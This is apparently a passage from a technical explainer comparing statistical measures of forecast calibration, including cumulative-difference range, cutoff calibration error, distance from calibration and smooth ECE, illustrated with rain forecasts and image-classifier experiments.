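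Even when the gap is real, its reported size is usually too large, because the search tends to pick windows where chance adds to the true error. One can correct for this by finding the worst window on half of the data, then measuring the gap over the same range of predictions on the other half. The second estimate is noisier than one using all the data, but the search doesn't inflate it. If it has the opposite sign, the first was probably a fluke.

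### Similar predictions and similar inputs

All these windows group cases by prediction, so they can't show errors that cancel out among cases with the same prediction. For example, the earlier forecaster always says 0.5 for two kinds of case whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Every forecast is off by 0.4, but there is no systematic gap in any window.

Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, proposed measuring the worst local error as a maximum over neighbourhoods of inputs. For a given picture, their local calibration error uses only the pictures in the same one of 15 equal-width confidence bins. It averages their residuals, giving more weight to pictures that resemble the given one. A separate, pretrained network supplies the features that determine resemblance. The maximum local calibration error (MLCE) is the largest absolute value of this average over all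 pictures.

They tested the measure on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with ImageNet photographs. The smallest ordinary gap in any confidence bin was 0.006, but the local error in that bin averaged 0.041. The classifier was overconfident on some groups of similar pictures and underconfident on others, and these errors nearly cancelled. A sliding window would miss most of this because pictures from both groups have similar confidences, so they fall in the same windows.

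MLCE has a similar window-size problem, because its bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall as pictures become less alike. When the bandwidth was very small, only the picture itself counted in each neighbourhood, and MLCE was 1, a value that a single confident mistake is enough to produce. When it was very large, resemblance no longer mattered, and MLCE approached the ordinary MCE. Luo and colleagues plotted MLCE against the bandwidth and picked values between these extremes, which is reasonable but partly a matter of judgment. Their theorem on sample size also shows that small neighbourhoods require many more cases. The number that guarantees a given accuracy grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the smallest average weight in any neighbourhood, so halving α multiplies that number by 16.

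Lane describes a simpler measure, the proximity-informed ECE of Xiong and colleagues. It sorts cases into 15 groups by confidence and 10 by how close their inputs are to their ten nearest neighbours, then averages the gaps over all 150 combinations. Xiong and colleagues found that models tend to be overconfident on unusual inputs and underconfident on common ones, which ordinary bins can hide. Like MLCE, the measure requires the inputs or features computed from them. A sliding window needs only the predictions and outcomes, so outsiders can use it on a model whose inputs are confidential.

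## Can all windows be searched without choosing a width?

A single search can cover windows of every size if each window is weighted in proportion to the number of cases in it. This means dividing a window's summed residuals by n, the total number of cases, instead of by s, the number of cases in the window. Small windows are noisy, but this weighting gives them little influence, so the search needs no minimum window size.

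Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes n = 10,000 predictions near 0.5. In a window of s predictions, the sum of the residuals has a standard deviation of 0.5√s. Dividing the sum by s gives the window's gap, whose standard deviation is 0.5/√s and grows as the window shrinks. Dividing the sum by n instead gives a standard deviation of 0.5√s/n, which shrinks with the window.

| Cases in the window | Noise after dividing by s | Noise after dividing by n |
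|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Among 10,000 cases, four can contribute at most 4/10,000, even if all four predictions are as wrong as possible. The search can therefore include every interval, meaning a run of neighbouring cases of any length. There are about 50 million intervals, and the noise in each is at most 0.005.

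### The graph of cumulative differences

The search uses the running sums of residuals again. Dividing them by n gives the cumulative differences:

C_k = (1/n) Σ_{i≤k} (y_i − p_i), with C₀ = 0.

The cases are in order of prediction. For the twelve rain forecasts, the values are:

| After case | Prediction | Running sum | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.017 |
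| 3 | 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.038 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −0.80 | −0.067 |
| 5 | 0.42 | −0.22 | −0.018 |
| 6 | 0.48 | +0.30 | +0.025 |
| 7 | 0.52 | +0.78 | +0.065 |
| 8 | 0.58 | +1.20 | +0.100 |
| 9 | 0.65 | +0.55 | +0.046 |
| 10 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.017 |
| 11 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.004 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues plot C_k against k/n, the share of cases up to that point. The slope between two points a and b on this graph is

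(C_b − C_a) / (b/n − a/n) = (sum of the residuals of cases a + 1 to b) / (b − a).

The right side is the average residual of those cases. The graph therefore rises where the predictions are too low, falls where they are too high, and stays roughly flat where they are calibrated. In the table, its height climbs from −0.067 after case 4 to 0.100 after case 8. This rise of 0.167 over a third of the cases gives a slope of 0.5, which is the gap that the worst-window search found for predictions from 0.42 to 0.58.

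On this graph, the worst-window gap is the steepest average slope over a stretch of fixed length. If we divide by n instead of s, we look for the largest rise or fall over a stretch of any length.

The graph takes some practice to read. Its horizontal axis shows the share of cases, not the probability, so the predictions need their own labels along it. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the line drifts up and down by chance, and the drift can look like a trend because neighbouring values of the running sum share almost all their terms. To show the scale of this chance variation, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues draw a triangle at the origin whose height is four times the standard deviation of the final value under perfect calibration.

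These plots go back to Mark Tygert's *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020). One of its examples has a sudden change in calibration that is hard to see in an ordinary reliability diagram.

### Maximum deviation and range

Two numbers summarise how far the graph strays from a flat line:

- maximum deviation = max_k |C_k|
- range = max_k C_k − min_k C_k, where C₀ = 0 counts as one of the values.

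The maximum deviation is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov, who used the same idea in the 1930s to compare probability distributions. The range is a Kuiper statistic, named after Nicolaas Kuiper, who published this variant in 1960. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the two statistics ECCE-MAD and ECCE-R, where ECCE stands for "empirical cumulative calibration error".

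The range is the result of the search over all intervals. The residuals of cases a + 1 to b, summed and divided by n, come to C_b − C_a. The largest absolute difference between any two values of C is the highest value minus the lowest. So

range = max over all intervals of |sum of residuals in the interval| / n.

One pass through the sorted cases is enough, since the program only has to store the highest and lowest running sums so far. The worst interval lies between those two points. The predictions in that interval were too low if the low point comes first and too high if the high point does.

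For the twelve forecasts, the running sum is lowest, at −0.80, after case 4 and highest, at +1.20, after case 8. The range is 2.00/12 = 0.167, and the worst interval consists of the four wet days with predictions from 0.42 to 0.58. (Binned ECE with three equal-width bins is also 0.167, by coincidence.) The maximum deviation is 1.20/12 = 0.10.

The maximum deviation is smaller here because it considers only intervals that start at the lowest prediction. It is always between half the range and the full range. It also depends on whether we count from the lowest prediction or the highest. Suppose the average residual is −0.1 in the lower half of the predictions and +0.2 in the upper half. If we count from the bottom, the cumulative difference falls to −0.05 and then rises to +0.05, so the maximum deviation is 0.05. If we count from the top, the cumulative difference reaches 0.10 halfway, so the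 maximum deviation is 0.10.

The direction of counting matters in practice because it reverses when a forecaster predicts the chance of a dry day instead of rain. The range is 0.10 either way, so it is the better choice for yes-or-no forecasts.

### How large a range can chance produce?

Neither number is zero in a finite sample, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The natural yardstick is the standard deviation of the final value C_n under perfect calibration:

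σ_n = (1/n) √( Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ).

σ_n is at most 1/(2√n). For a large sample from a calibrated forecaster, the graph divided by σ_n behaves like Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely many tiny steps. Mathematicians worked out the distributions of Brownian motion's largest absolute value and range in the 1950s. Their means are about 1.25 and 1.60, so the graph's range averages about 1.6σ_n for a calibrated forecaster.

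Tygert (2022), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, turned these results into significance tests. If x is the observed range divided by σ_n, the probability that chance alone would produce a range at least that large is approximately

1 − Σ_{k≥1} [ 8/x² + 8/((2k−1)²π²) ] exp( −(2k−1)²π²/(2x²) ).

A few terms of the sum are enough to calculate the probability, which falls to 5% at x = 2.50. A similar formula for the maximum deviation gives 5% at 2.24. With 10,000 predictions near 0.5, σ_n is 0.005, so a calibrated forecaster's range averages 0.008 and exceeds 0.0125 5% of the time.

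For the twelve forecasts, σ_n is 0.123, so the range is 1.36 times σ_n, which is below the average for a calibrated forecaster. The formula gives a probability of about 0.64. Twelve cases are too few for the approximation to be precise, but the range gives no reason to doubt that the forecasts are calibrated.

Tygert checked the approximation on 100,000 simulated data sets from a perfectly calibrated forecaster at each of the sample sizes 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The calculated probabilities were slightly too high on average, with the largest excess at 100 cases, so the test raises false alarms less often than its nominal rate. However, the theory assumes that outcomes are independent, which is not true of neighbouring pixels in an image or repeated measurements of one patient.

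Tied predictions can distort the range as well as a window's gap. In the earlier example, 485 of 500 answers with a confidence of 0.95 were right. The range should be 0.02, but it comes out at 0.049 if the software lists the 15 wrong answers first. Tygert merges tied cases into a single weighted case with their average outcome. The alternative is to shuffle the tied cases at random, which usually causes little distortion.

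The range divided by σ_n measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, not the size of the error. The undivided range is better for comparing how badly two models are calibrated, but it still depends on the sample size. For a calibrated forecaster with predictions near 0.5, the range averages 0.036 on 500 cases and 0.011 on 5,000. ECE with ten bins would average 0.056 and 0.018, so the range is less noisy, but its noise is not negligible.

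### Experiments against binned measures

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues compared the cumulative measures with binned ones on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. In one comparison, they increased the number of cases but kept 16 in each bin. The binned errors stayed about the same as the sample grew, and they were nearly the same for perfectly calibrated and miscalibrated data. The cumulative measures shrank towards zero for the calibrated data but stayed level for the miscalibrated data. In one miscalibrated data set of 32,768 cases, the range was 0.023, or about ten times σ_n, and the maximum deviation was 0.012.

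The binned measures failed because each bin held too few cases. With 16 cases per bin and predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08, and adding more bins of the same size does not reduce it. But few people would divide 32,768 cases into 2,048 bins. With 32 bins of 1,024 cases, chance would produce a gap of only about 0.01. The experiment illustrates the accompanying theorem, that a binned measure can detect every kind of miscalibration only if the number of cases per bin grows without limit, but it isn't evidence against sensibly chosen bins.

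The second set of experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the 1,281,167 training pictures of ImageNet. The prediction was the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Five single classes, each with 1,300 pictures, and the full set gave these results:

| Pictures | Maximum deviation | Range | Range divided by σ_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night snake | 0.081 | 0.083 | 6.8 |
| Sidewinder | 0.071 | 0.108 | 8.3 |
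| Husky | 0.055 | 0.067 | 5.2 |
| Wild boar | 0.116 | 0.117 | 10.2 |
| Sunglasses | 0.100 | 0.100 | 8.0 |
| All 1,000 classes | 0.033 | 0.033 | 112 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these values. For the single classes, the binned errors varied enormously with the number of bins, and nothing in the plots indicated which number was right. The full set has by far the strongest evidence of miscalibration but the smallest range, because σ_n is tiny in a sample of more than a million. The flat stretch at the end of its cumulative graph shows that the third of the pictures with a confidence of at least 0.97 were well calibrated, which was hard to see in the reliability diagrams. These figures demonstrate the method but are little guide to how the classifier would do on new pictures, since it was trained on these ones.

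Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that binned errors are "unreliable and largely unusable", which is stronger than their own results support. They concede that binned errors could be decent measures on the full ImageNet set, where the errors changed relatively little between 8 and 1,024 bins. Their conclusion is much better supported for samples of about a thousand.

They also stress that the cumulative measures have no settings, so an analyst cannot adjust them to get a preferred result. Lane sees the same advantage if regulators ever use calibration measures to check compliance. This is a benefit, but an analyst can still choose between the maximum deviation and the range, and between top-label confidence and the probability of a particular class. The weighting by interval size is also a choice, though it is the same for everyone.

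### Cutoff calibration error

The range describes a sample. The corresponding quantity for the whole population is the cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues define as

cutoff calibration error = sup_I | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I} ] |.

Here I is any interval of predicted values, such as 0.42 to 0.58, and "sup" means the largest value over all intervals. The indicator 1{f(X) ∈ I} equals 1 when a case's prediction is in the interval and 0 otherwise. The average is over the whole population, so cases outside the interval count as zero. The name refers to decisions that depend on whether a prediction is above some cutoff, such as a doctor's rule to treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 80%.

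Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that at least two other groups independently arrived at equivalent measures. One was looking for measures that reward honest forecasts, and the other for predictions that serve many decision-makers at once.

Cutoff calibration error is never larger than true ECE, because residuals of opposite sign can cancel inside an interval but not in true ECE. If the calibration curve stays on one side of the diagonal, as it does for a model that is overconfident at every predicted probability, nothing cancels and the two are equal. If the curve crosses the diagonal once, one side of the crossing contains at least half of the error, so cutoff calibration error is at least half of true ECE. With two crossings it is at least a third, and so on.

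The plug-in estimate replaces the population average with the sample average:

estimate = max_I | (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i) · 1{p_i ∈ I} |.

This is exactly the range of the cumulative differences, as long as tied predictions stay together. Rossellini and colleagues proved that for any fixed predictor and any population, the estimate differs from the true cutoff calibration error by at most

(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

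with probability at least 1 − δ. They need no assumption about the calibration curve, only independent cases from the population. No such guarantee exists for the true ECE of a predictor with continuous outputs.

The bound shrinks with the square root of n, which is the best rate one can hope for. Halving it takes four times as many cases, compared with eight times for binned ECE under the slope assumption of Futami and Fujisawa. But the constant is large. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is (20 + 2.45)/100, or 0.22. Under this guarantee, a model with an estimated cutoff calibration error of 0.01 could have a true error of up to 0.23.

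Below about 500 cases, the bound is greater than 1 and carries no information. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes about 200,000 cases.

Nearly all of the 0.22 comes from the constant 20, which results from the proof technique. The proof first treats the residuals as purely random signs and bounds the average of the largest interval sum by 5/√n. A general inequality that converts random signs into residuals doubles this bound, and another that converts the result into a sampling error doubles it again. The 5 is also larger than necessary, because the average range of a long random walk is about 1.6√n. With 1.6 in place of 5, the constant would be about 6.4.

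The bound for 1,000 cases is 0.71, but actual estimates vary far less. Bairaktari and colleagues computed cutoff calibration error from that many cases in four simulated settings. The averages ranged from 0.030 to 0.136, with standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.016.

In the hardest of the four settings, the event was common at both ends of an input's scale and rare in the middle. The fitted logistic regression's predictions could only rise or only fall along the scale, so nearly all of them were close to 1/3. The cutoff estimate averaged 0.136, close to the true value of about 0.13. Binned ECE with ten bins averaged 0.064 with a standard deviation of 0.065, although the true ECE was about 0.26. Most of the predictions usually fell in a single bin, where the errors cancelled, and the result probably jumped whenever some predictions crossed the bin's edge. Intervals can separate these predictions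 because intervals depend only on the predictions' order.

A test of perfect calibration can use a much smaller threshold without any approximation. If calibration is perfect, the probability that the maximum deviation exceeds t is at most 2e^(−2nt²), by a version of Hoeffding's inequality for running sums. With 10,000 cases, this bound falls to 5% at t = 0.0136. The range can be at most twice the maximum deviation, so a range above 0.027 is firm evidence of some miscalibration. We need the looser bound only to claim that the error is small or to give a confidence interval for its size.

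### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Cutoff calibration error makes it possible to prove that a recalibration method works for every population, including methods whose outputs are too varied for a guarantee on true ECE. For isotonic regression, Rossellini and colleagues showed that the recalibrated predictions have a cutoff calibration error of at most

(30 + 2√(2 log(2/δ))) / √n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of cases used to fit the curve. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that is 0.35. The figure is too loose to certify a particular model, but it does show that the error vanishes as the data grow, whatever the original model was like.

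The twelve forecasts show why isotonic regression suits cutoff calibration error. It replaces the first four predictions with 0, the next six with 0.667 and the last two with 1. These are the outcome frequencies of the three groups, so the residuals in each group add up to zero, and so does the estimated cutoff calibration error on these twelve cases. The same kind of bound as before limits how much worse the recalibrated predictions will do on new cases. This is because the fitted curve never falls, so every interval of recalibrated predictions corresponds to an interval of original ones, and the search covers no additional groups of cases.

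For the same reason, a low score on the cases used for fitting is not evidence of good calibration. Isotonic regression always scores zero on those cases.

Platt scaling has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which the original model outputs only four values, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, equally often. Platt scaling leaves these predictions miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because its S-shaped curve has only two adjustable numbers and generally cannot match four separate frequencies. No measure of calibration would make this error disappear.

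They also propose a modified version that applies Platt scaling and then estimates the cutoff calibration error on the same data. If the estimate is below a tolerance, it keeps the scaled predictions. Otherwise it predicts the overall frequency of the event for every case. With high probability, the resulting error is at most the bound for isotonic regression plus the tolerance.

The tolerance they suggest is (20 + √(2 log 20))/√n, or 0.22 with 10,000 cases. That is too permissive to be much use with that many cases, because a model could be overconfident by 20 percentage points throughout and still pass. To catch a badly fitting curve, one could set a tolerance closer to the level that chance produces, such as 0.02 or 0.03, and the theorem would still hold. But the method would then fall back more often on the constant prediction, which is calibrated but useless for telling cases apart.

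### Severe errors in a rare range of predictions

The weighting that makes the search reliable also makes it insensitive to errors that affect few cases. If the cutoff calibration error is at most c, the average gap in an interval with a share w of all cases is at most c/w. With c = 0.01, the limit is 0.02 for an interval with half of the cases, 0.10 for one with a tenth, and 1 for one with 1%, where the predictions could be completely wrong.

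The range of the cumulative difference can miss a large error confined to a few predictions. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions between 0.4 and 0.6, and 200 neighbouring predictions are too high by 0.30 while the rest are calibrated. Those 200 add only 0.006 to the cumulative difference. The range averages 0.008 even for a perfectly calibrated model, so it would probably not reveal the error. A window of 200 cases would show a gap of about 0.30, while chance alone would produce a largest gap of between 0.09 and 0.16. The worst-window gap has the opposite weakness and can miss a small error spread over many predictions.

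Suppose instead that all 10,000 predictions are too high by 0.03. The range is about 0.03, or six times σ_n, which is too large to be due to chance. But a shift of 0.03 is hard to distinguish from chance in the worst window of 200. It therefore makes sense to report the range for the whole model and to add a window search, with its simulated chance level, for any part of the scale where an error would be serious.

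Errors that alternate in direction are harder for both to detect. Bairaktari and colleagues use such a pattern in one of their proofs. Each prediction is off by a third, in the opposite direction from its neighbours, so all but at most one of the errors in any interval cancel. In a milder version, the 10,000 predictions are divided into 100 narrow bands of equal size, alternately too high and too low by 0.2. The true ECE is 0.2, but the cutoff calibration error is only 0.002, because no interval has a larger net error than a single band. Real calibration curves are unlikely to look like this, but any measure that can be estimated without assumptions about the curve will miss some rapid swings.

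*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proposes a measure called rankECE that handles this pattern better and also needs no bins or window size. It multiplies the residuals of neighbouring cases and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ_{k<n} (y_k − p_k)(y_{k+1} − p_{k+1}).

Two neighbours have almost the same prediction, so they usually have almost the same true error, while the chance parts of their residuals are independent and average out. The expected product of their residuals is therefore close to the square of the true error, whether the predictions are too high or too low. On average, rankECE is never higher than the squared version of true ECE, and it is lower by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total of the rises and falls in the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal. If the curve never falls, V is at most 2, so the shortfall with 10,000 cases is at most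 0.0003.

For the twelve forecasts, rankECE is 0.066, about 1.2 standard deviations above the zero expected under perfect calibration. In the example with 100 alternating bands, it would be about 0.039, more than 15 standard deviations above zero. But squaring makes small errors very hard to detect. If all 10,000 predictions are too high by 0.03, the range would detect the error easily, but the expected rankECE is 0.0009, and its standard deviation from chance alone is about 0.0025.

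## Should a tiny change in the predictions be able to change the score?

Cutoff calibration error needs no bins, but like true ECE, it can change a great deal when the predictions change only slightly. Gopalan and Hu consider this a defect. They argue that moving a forecast from 60% to 59.999% should not greatly change the measured error, especially since low-precision arithmetic often discards such digits. Rossellini and colleagues are less troubled, because a tiny change can also push a forecast across the cutoff at which somebody acts.

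### Moving a forecast of 0.75 by one percentage point

Rossellini and colleagues give an example that can be restated in terms of weather. Suppose it rains on 75% of days, and a forecaster has an instrument X that shows each morning whether it will rain. The forecaster ignores the instrument and predicts 0.75 every day. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, so their true ECE is 0.

Now the forecaster lowers the forecast by a small amount ε on days when it will rain and raises it by ε on days when it will stay dry. With ε = 0.01, every wet day gets 0.74 and every dry day gets 0.76. The event always happens at one prediction and never at the other, so

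true ECE = 0.75 × (0.25 + ε) + 0.25 × (0.75 + ε) = 3/8 + ε.

However small ε is, true ECE stays above 0.375, and at ε = 0 it drops to zero. In mathematical terms, it is discontinuous.

Cutoff calibration error jumps too. An interval that includes 0.74 but not 0.76 has an average residual of 0.75 × (0.25 + ε), counting the other days as zero, which is just over 3/16, or about 0.19. An interval that includes both has an average residual of only ε/2, because the errors nearly cancel. The jump is half the size of true ECE's because true ECE adds the sizes of the two errors, which no single interval can do.

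The Brier score barely changes, rising from 0.1875 to 0.1951 when ε is 0.01. But two of its three parts jump, reliability from 0 to 0.1951 and resolution from 0 to 0.1875. The new forecasts identify exactly which days will be wet, so anyone who knew what each value signalled could correct them, but taken at face value they are badly miscalibrated. Rounded to the nearest five percentage points, they are still a calibrated forecast of 0.75.

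### Distance from calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, start from the second way of reading such forecasts. They ask how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated:

distance from calibration = min_g E| f(X) − g(X) |,

where g ranges over all perfectly calibrated predictors that use the same inputs. In the rain example, the constant forecast of 0.75 is calibrated and lies ε away, so the distance is at most ε. (It is exactly ε, since the only other calibrated forecast based on X is to say 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, which is much further away.)

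The distance from calibration never changes by more than the average change in the predictions. Suppose the predictions f are at distance d from the nearest calibrated predictor, and they change by 0.01 on average. That calibrated predictor is at most d + 0.01 from the new predictions, so the distance rises by at most 0.01. The same argument in reverse shows that it falls by at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that any other measure that has this property and is zero for every calibrated predictor is never larger than the distance.

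If we treat the twelve rain forecasts as the whole population, one calibrated alternative assigns 0 to cases 1 and 2, 1/3 to cases 3 to 5, 0.6 to cases 6 to 10, and 1 to cases 11 and 12. Each value matches the frequency of rain in its group. Replacing the original forecasts with these values changes them by 0.084 on average, so the distance is at most 0.084, while true ECE is 0.367.

Finding the exact distance is harder. Every calibrated predictor corresponds to some way of grouping the inputs, and twelve inputs can be grouped in about 4.2 million ways. The distance also depends on the inputs themselves, so it can't be computed from predictions and outcomes alone.

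Błasiok and colleagues show this with two populations that produce identical tables. In a weather version, a forecaster says 0.4 on half of all days and 0.6 on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the 0.4 days and 40% of the 0.6 days. If every 0.4 day really had a 60% chance of rain and every 0.6 day a 40% chance, the nearest calibrated forecast is a constant 0.5, at a distance of 0.10.

Or perhaps a fifth of the 0.4 days were certain to be wet, a fifth of the 0.6 days were certain to be dry, and all other days had an even chance. Swapping the two forecasts on only the certain days would make the forecaster calibrated. This changes the forecast by 0.2 on a fifth of all days, so the distance is at most 0.04.

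No amount of data on predictions and outcomes can distinguish these populations. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define the lower distance, which is roughly the smallest distance compatible with the table. They prove that the actual distance is at least the lower distance and at most four times its square root. A sample can show that the actual distance is close to zero, but it cannot always determine its value.

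### Smooth calibration error

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster had already proposed a suitable measure in 2008, under the name "weak calibration". It multiplies each residual by a weight that depends on the prediction, averages the products, and reports the largest average that any permitted weighting can reach:

smooth calibration error = max_w E[ w(f(X)) (Y − f(X)) ].

The weights lie between −1 and 1, and nearby predictions must get similar weights. For any two predictions u and v, the weights w(u) and w(v) may differ by at most |u − v|. In the rain example, if the weight at 0.74 is 1, the weight at 0.76 must be at least 0.98. The positive and negative residuals therefore get nearly the same weight and almost cancel, so the smooth calibration error is only 0.0088.

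Błasiok and colleagues proved that this quantity always lies between half and twice the lower distance. They call this close connection somewhat surprising, since one quantity is defined by a search over weights and the other by a search over calibrated predictors. They also gave the first efficient algorithm for computing the quantity, which solves a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of cases.

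When the forecasts are right on average, as the twelve rain forecasts are, the smooth calibration error is simply the area under a graph of the absolute cumulative difference, plotted against the prediction instead of the share of cases. For the twelve forecasts, this area is 0.030. The range and the maximum deviation measure the graph's height instead. Moving some forecasts from 0.75 to 0.74 and others to 0.76 creates a spike 0.19 high but only 0.02 wide, so the height jumps while the area barely changes.

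These values can be much smaller than those of other measures for the same predictor, so they need careful reading. Suppose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with those below 0.5 too low by 0.1 and those above 0.5 too high by 0.1. True ECE is 0.1, cutoff calibration error is 0.05 and smooth calibration error is 0.025. If all the predictions were too high by 0.1, all three measures would be 0.1.

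Błasiok and colleagues recommend a close relative for practical work, the Laplace kernel calibration error. It needs no search over weights:

kernel calibration error = √( (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (y_i − p_i)(y_j − p_j) e^(−|p_i − p_j|) ).

Pairs of cases with similar predictions get the most weight. Replacing the Laplace kernel with a Gaussian one breaks the guarantee, because the result can then be extremely small even for predictors that are far from calibrated.

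### Bins with a penalty for width

Binned ECE can also give a guarantee about the distance after a small repair. Replace every prediction with the outcome frequency in its bin. The new predictions are calibrated, and none of them has moved by more than the bin's gap plus the bin's width. So for any set of bins and unlimited data,

distance from calibration ≤ binned ECE + average bin width,

where the average weights each bin's width by its share of cases. Błasiok and colleagues define the interval calibration error as the smallest value the right-hand side can take over all possible sets of bins. Wide bins let errors cancel but cost more in width, so there is no longer any advantage in choosing a single bin.

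In the rain example, one bin from 0.74 to 0.76 has a binned ECE of 0.005 and a width of 0.02, for a total of 0.025. For the twelve forecasts, the binning with the lowest total puts cases 3 to 5 in one bin, cases 6 to 10 in another and each remaining case in its own bin. Binned ECE is then 0.037 and the average width is 0.155, so the interval calibration error is 0.19.

Searching all sets of bins is awkward, so Błasiok and colleagues also define a version that is easier to estimate:

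1. Take equal-width bins of width 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
2. For each width, shift all the edges together by a random amount, compute binned ECE, and average the result over many random shifts.
3. Add the bin width to each average, and report the smallest total.

The random shifts smooth out the jumps at bin edges. If two predictions are 0.001 apart and the bins are 0.1 wide, an edge falls between them in only one shift out of a hundred. Błasiok and colleagues show that this version, too, is at least the distance from calibration and at most six times the square root of the lower distance.

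The bin-width penalty makes small calibration errors hard to detect. With ten equal-width bins, a model with a binned ECE of 0.02 scores 0.12, because the bin width of 0.1 is added. Narrower bins reduce the penalty but add noise. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 10,000 predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score is lowest with about 64 bins, where noise adds 0.025 and the width adds 0.016. So 0.04 is the best score to expect from 10,000 cases. Halving it takes about eight times as much data, which is consistent with Błasiok and colleagues' theorem on sample size.

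They also prove that the exact interval calibration error, which searches all sets of bins, can itself jump. For example, a predictor might make four equally common predictions of 0.4, 0.4999, 0.5001 and 0.6, where the event happens in 0%, 90%, 10% and 100% of cases, respectively. Pairing the lower two and the upper two makes the errors in each bin cancel almost exactly, so the total is about 0.1, almost all from the bins' widths. If the two middle predictions both become 0.5, no set of bins can separate them, and the lowest possible total is 0.2. The bounds still hold, so the measure can jump only where the predictor is not perfectly calibrated.

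### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, suspected that binned ECE remained popular partly because people can read it off a reliability diagram, and that better measures had no such picture. Their replacement has one. It averages the residuals of cases with nearby predictions, using a kernel K of width σ, and adds up the absolute values:

smooth ECE at width σ = ∫₀¹ | (1/n) Σ_i K_σ(t, p_i) (y_i − p_i) | dt.

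The kernel is a bell curve, except that any weight that would fall below 0 or above 1 is reflected back into the range. Without this, predictions near 0 and 1 would get only about half the weight of those in the middle.

The kernel smooths residuals instead of outcomes, so with unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated predictor has a smooth ECE of zero at any kernel width.

The width, σ, is set automatically to the value at which it equals the smooth ECE, and that value is also the reported score. Smooth ECE falls as σ rises, so there is only one such value, and Lane describes a binary search for finding it. The rule balances the shift from blurring the predictions, which is similar to σ, against the shift from correcting the blurred predictions, which is similar to the remaining error. A score of 0.05 therefore means, roughly, that moving the predictions by about 0.05 on average, with some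 randomness, could make them perfectly calibrated.

Statisticians usually smooth because they have too little data, and they narrow the kernel as the sample grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran keep the smoothing even with unlimited data, because a tiny change in the predictions can completely change the true calibration curve, as in the rain example.

For the twelve forecasts, smooth ECE is about 0.13. For the rain example, the measures compare as follows.

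| Measure | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| True ECE | 0.385 | 0.3751 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.195 | 0.1876 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.055 | 0.0055 |
| Interval calibration error | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0088 | 0.00009 |

All six are zero when ε is zero, but only the last four approach zero gradually as ε shrinks. Smooth ECE approaches it more slowly than the other three, in proportion to the square root of ε. Smooth ECE is easy to confuse with smooth calibration error, which is six times smaller in the middle column, so a report should give the full name or the formula.

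The free Python package `relplot` computes smooth ECE and draws the matching diagram. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), which is about testing many hypotheses at once, fixed σ at 0.1 instead of using the automatic width and found that the smoothed diagram mostly agreed with the binned one. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found it hard to choose between histogram binning and isotonic regression using plots of smooth ECE, because the plots do not show how sharp the recalibrated predictions are.

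### Which weights a measure allows

True ECE, cutoff calibration error and smooth calibration error all fit the same formula. Each is the largest value of

| E[ w(f(X)) (Y − f(X)) ] |

over some set of weight functions w, and they differ only in the set.

| Weights allowed | Measure | Best weights at 0.74 and 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything between −1 and 1 | True ECE | 1 and −1 |
| 1 inside one interval, 0 outside | Cutoff calibration error | 1 and 0 |
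| Between −1 and 1, changing slowly | Smooth calibration error | 1 and 0.98 |

For true ECE, Gopalan and Hu show that the best weights are 1 where the calibration curve lies above the diagonal and −1 where it lies below, so the residuals don't cancel. But these weights may have to switch sign at every prediction, which is why true ECE is not testable.

An interval's weights change suddenly only at its two ends, which is few enough places for reliable estimation. But one sudden change can separate 0.74 from 0.76, so cutoff calibration error can still jump when a prediction moves from one to the other. Weights that change slowly with the prediction prevent these jumps.

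The choice of intervals is less arbitrary than it looks. Rossellini and colleagues consider all weights between −1 and 1 whose rises and falls add up to at most M, where M is at least 2. The largest error over this larger set is at least the cutoff calibration error and at most 3(M + 1) times as large, which is 9 times when M = 2. So a predictor with a very small cutoff calibration error also has a small error under any weighting that changes direction only a few times.

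They also prove that

(distance from calibration)² / 9 ≤ cutoff calibration error ≤ true ECE.

A small true ECE therefore guarantees a small cutoff calibration error, which guarantees a small distance. The second guarantee is weak in practice, because a cutoff calibration error of 0.01 still allows a distance of up to 0.3. Neither guarantee works in reverse. The rain example has a tiny distance but a cutoff calibration error of 0.19, and the earlier example with 100 alternating bands has a tiny cutoff calibration error but a true ECE of 0.2.

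### Do the jumps matter for real models?

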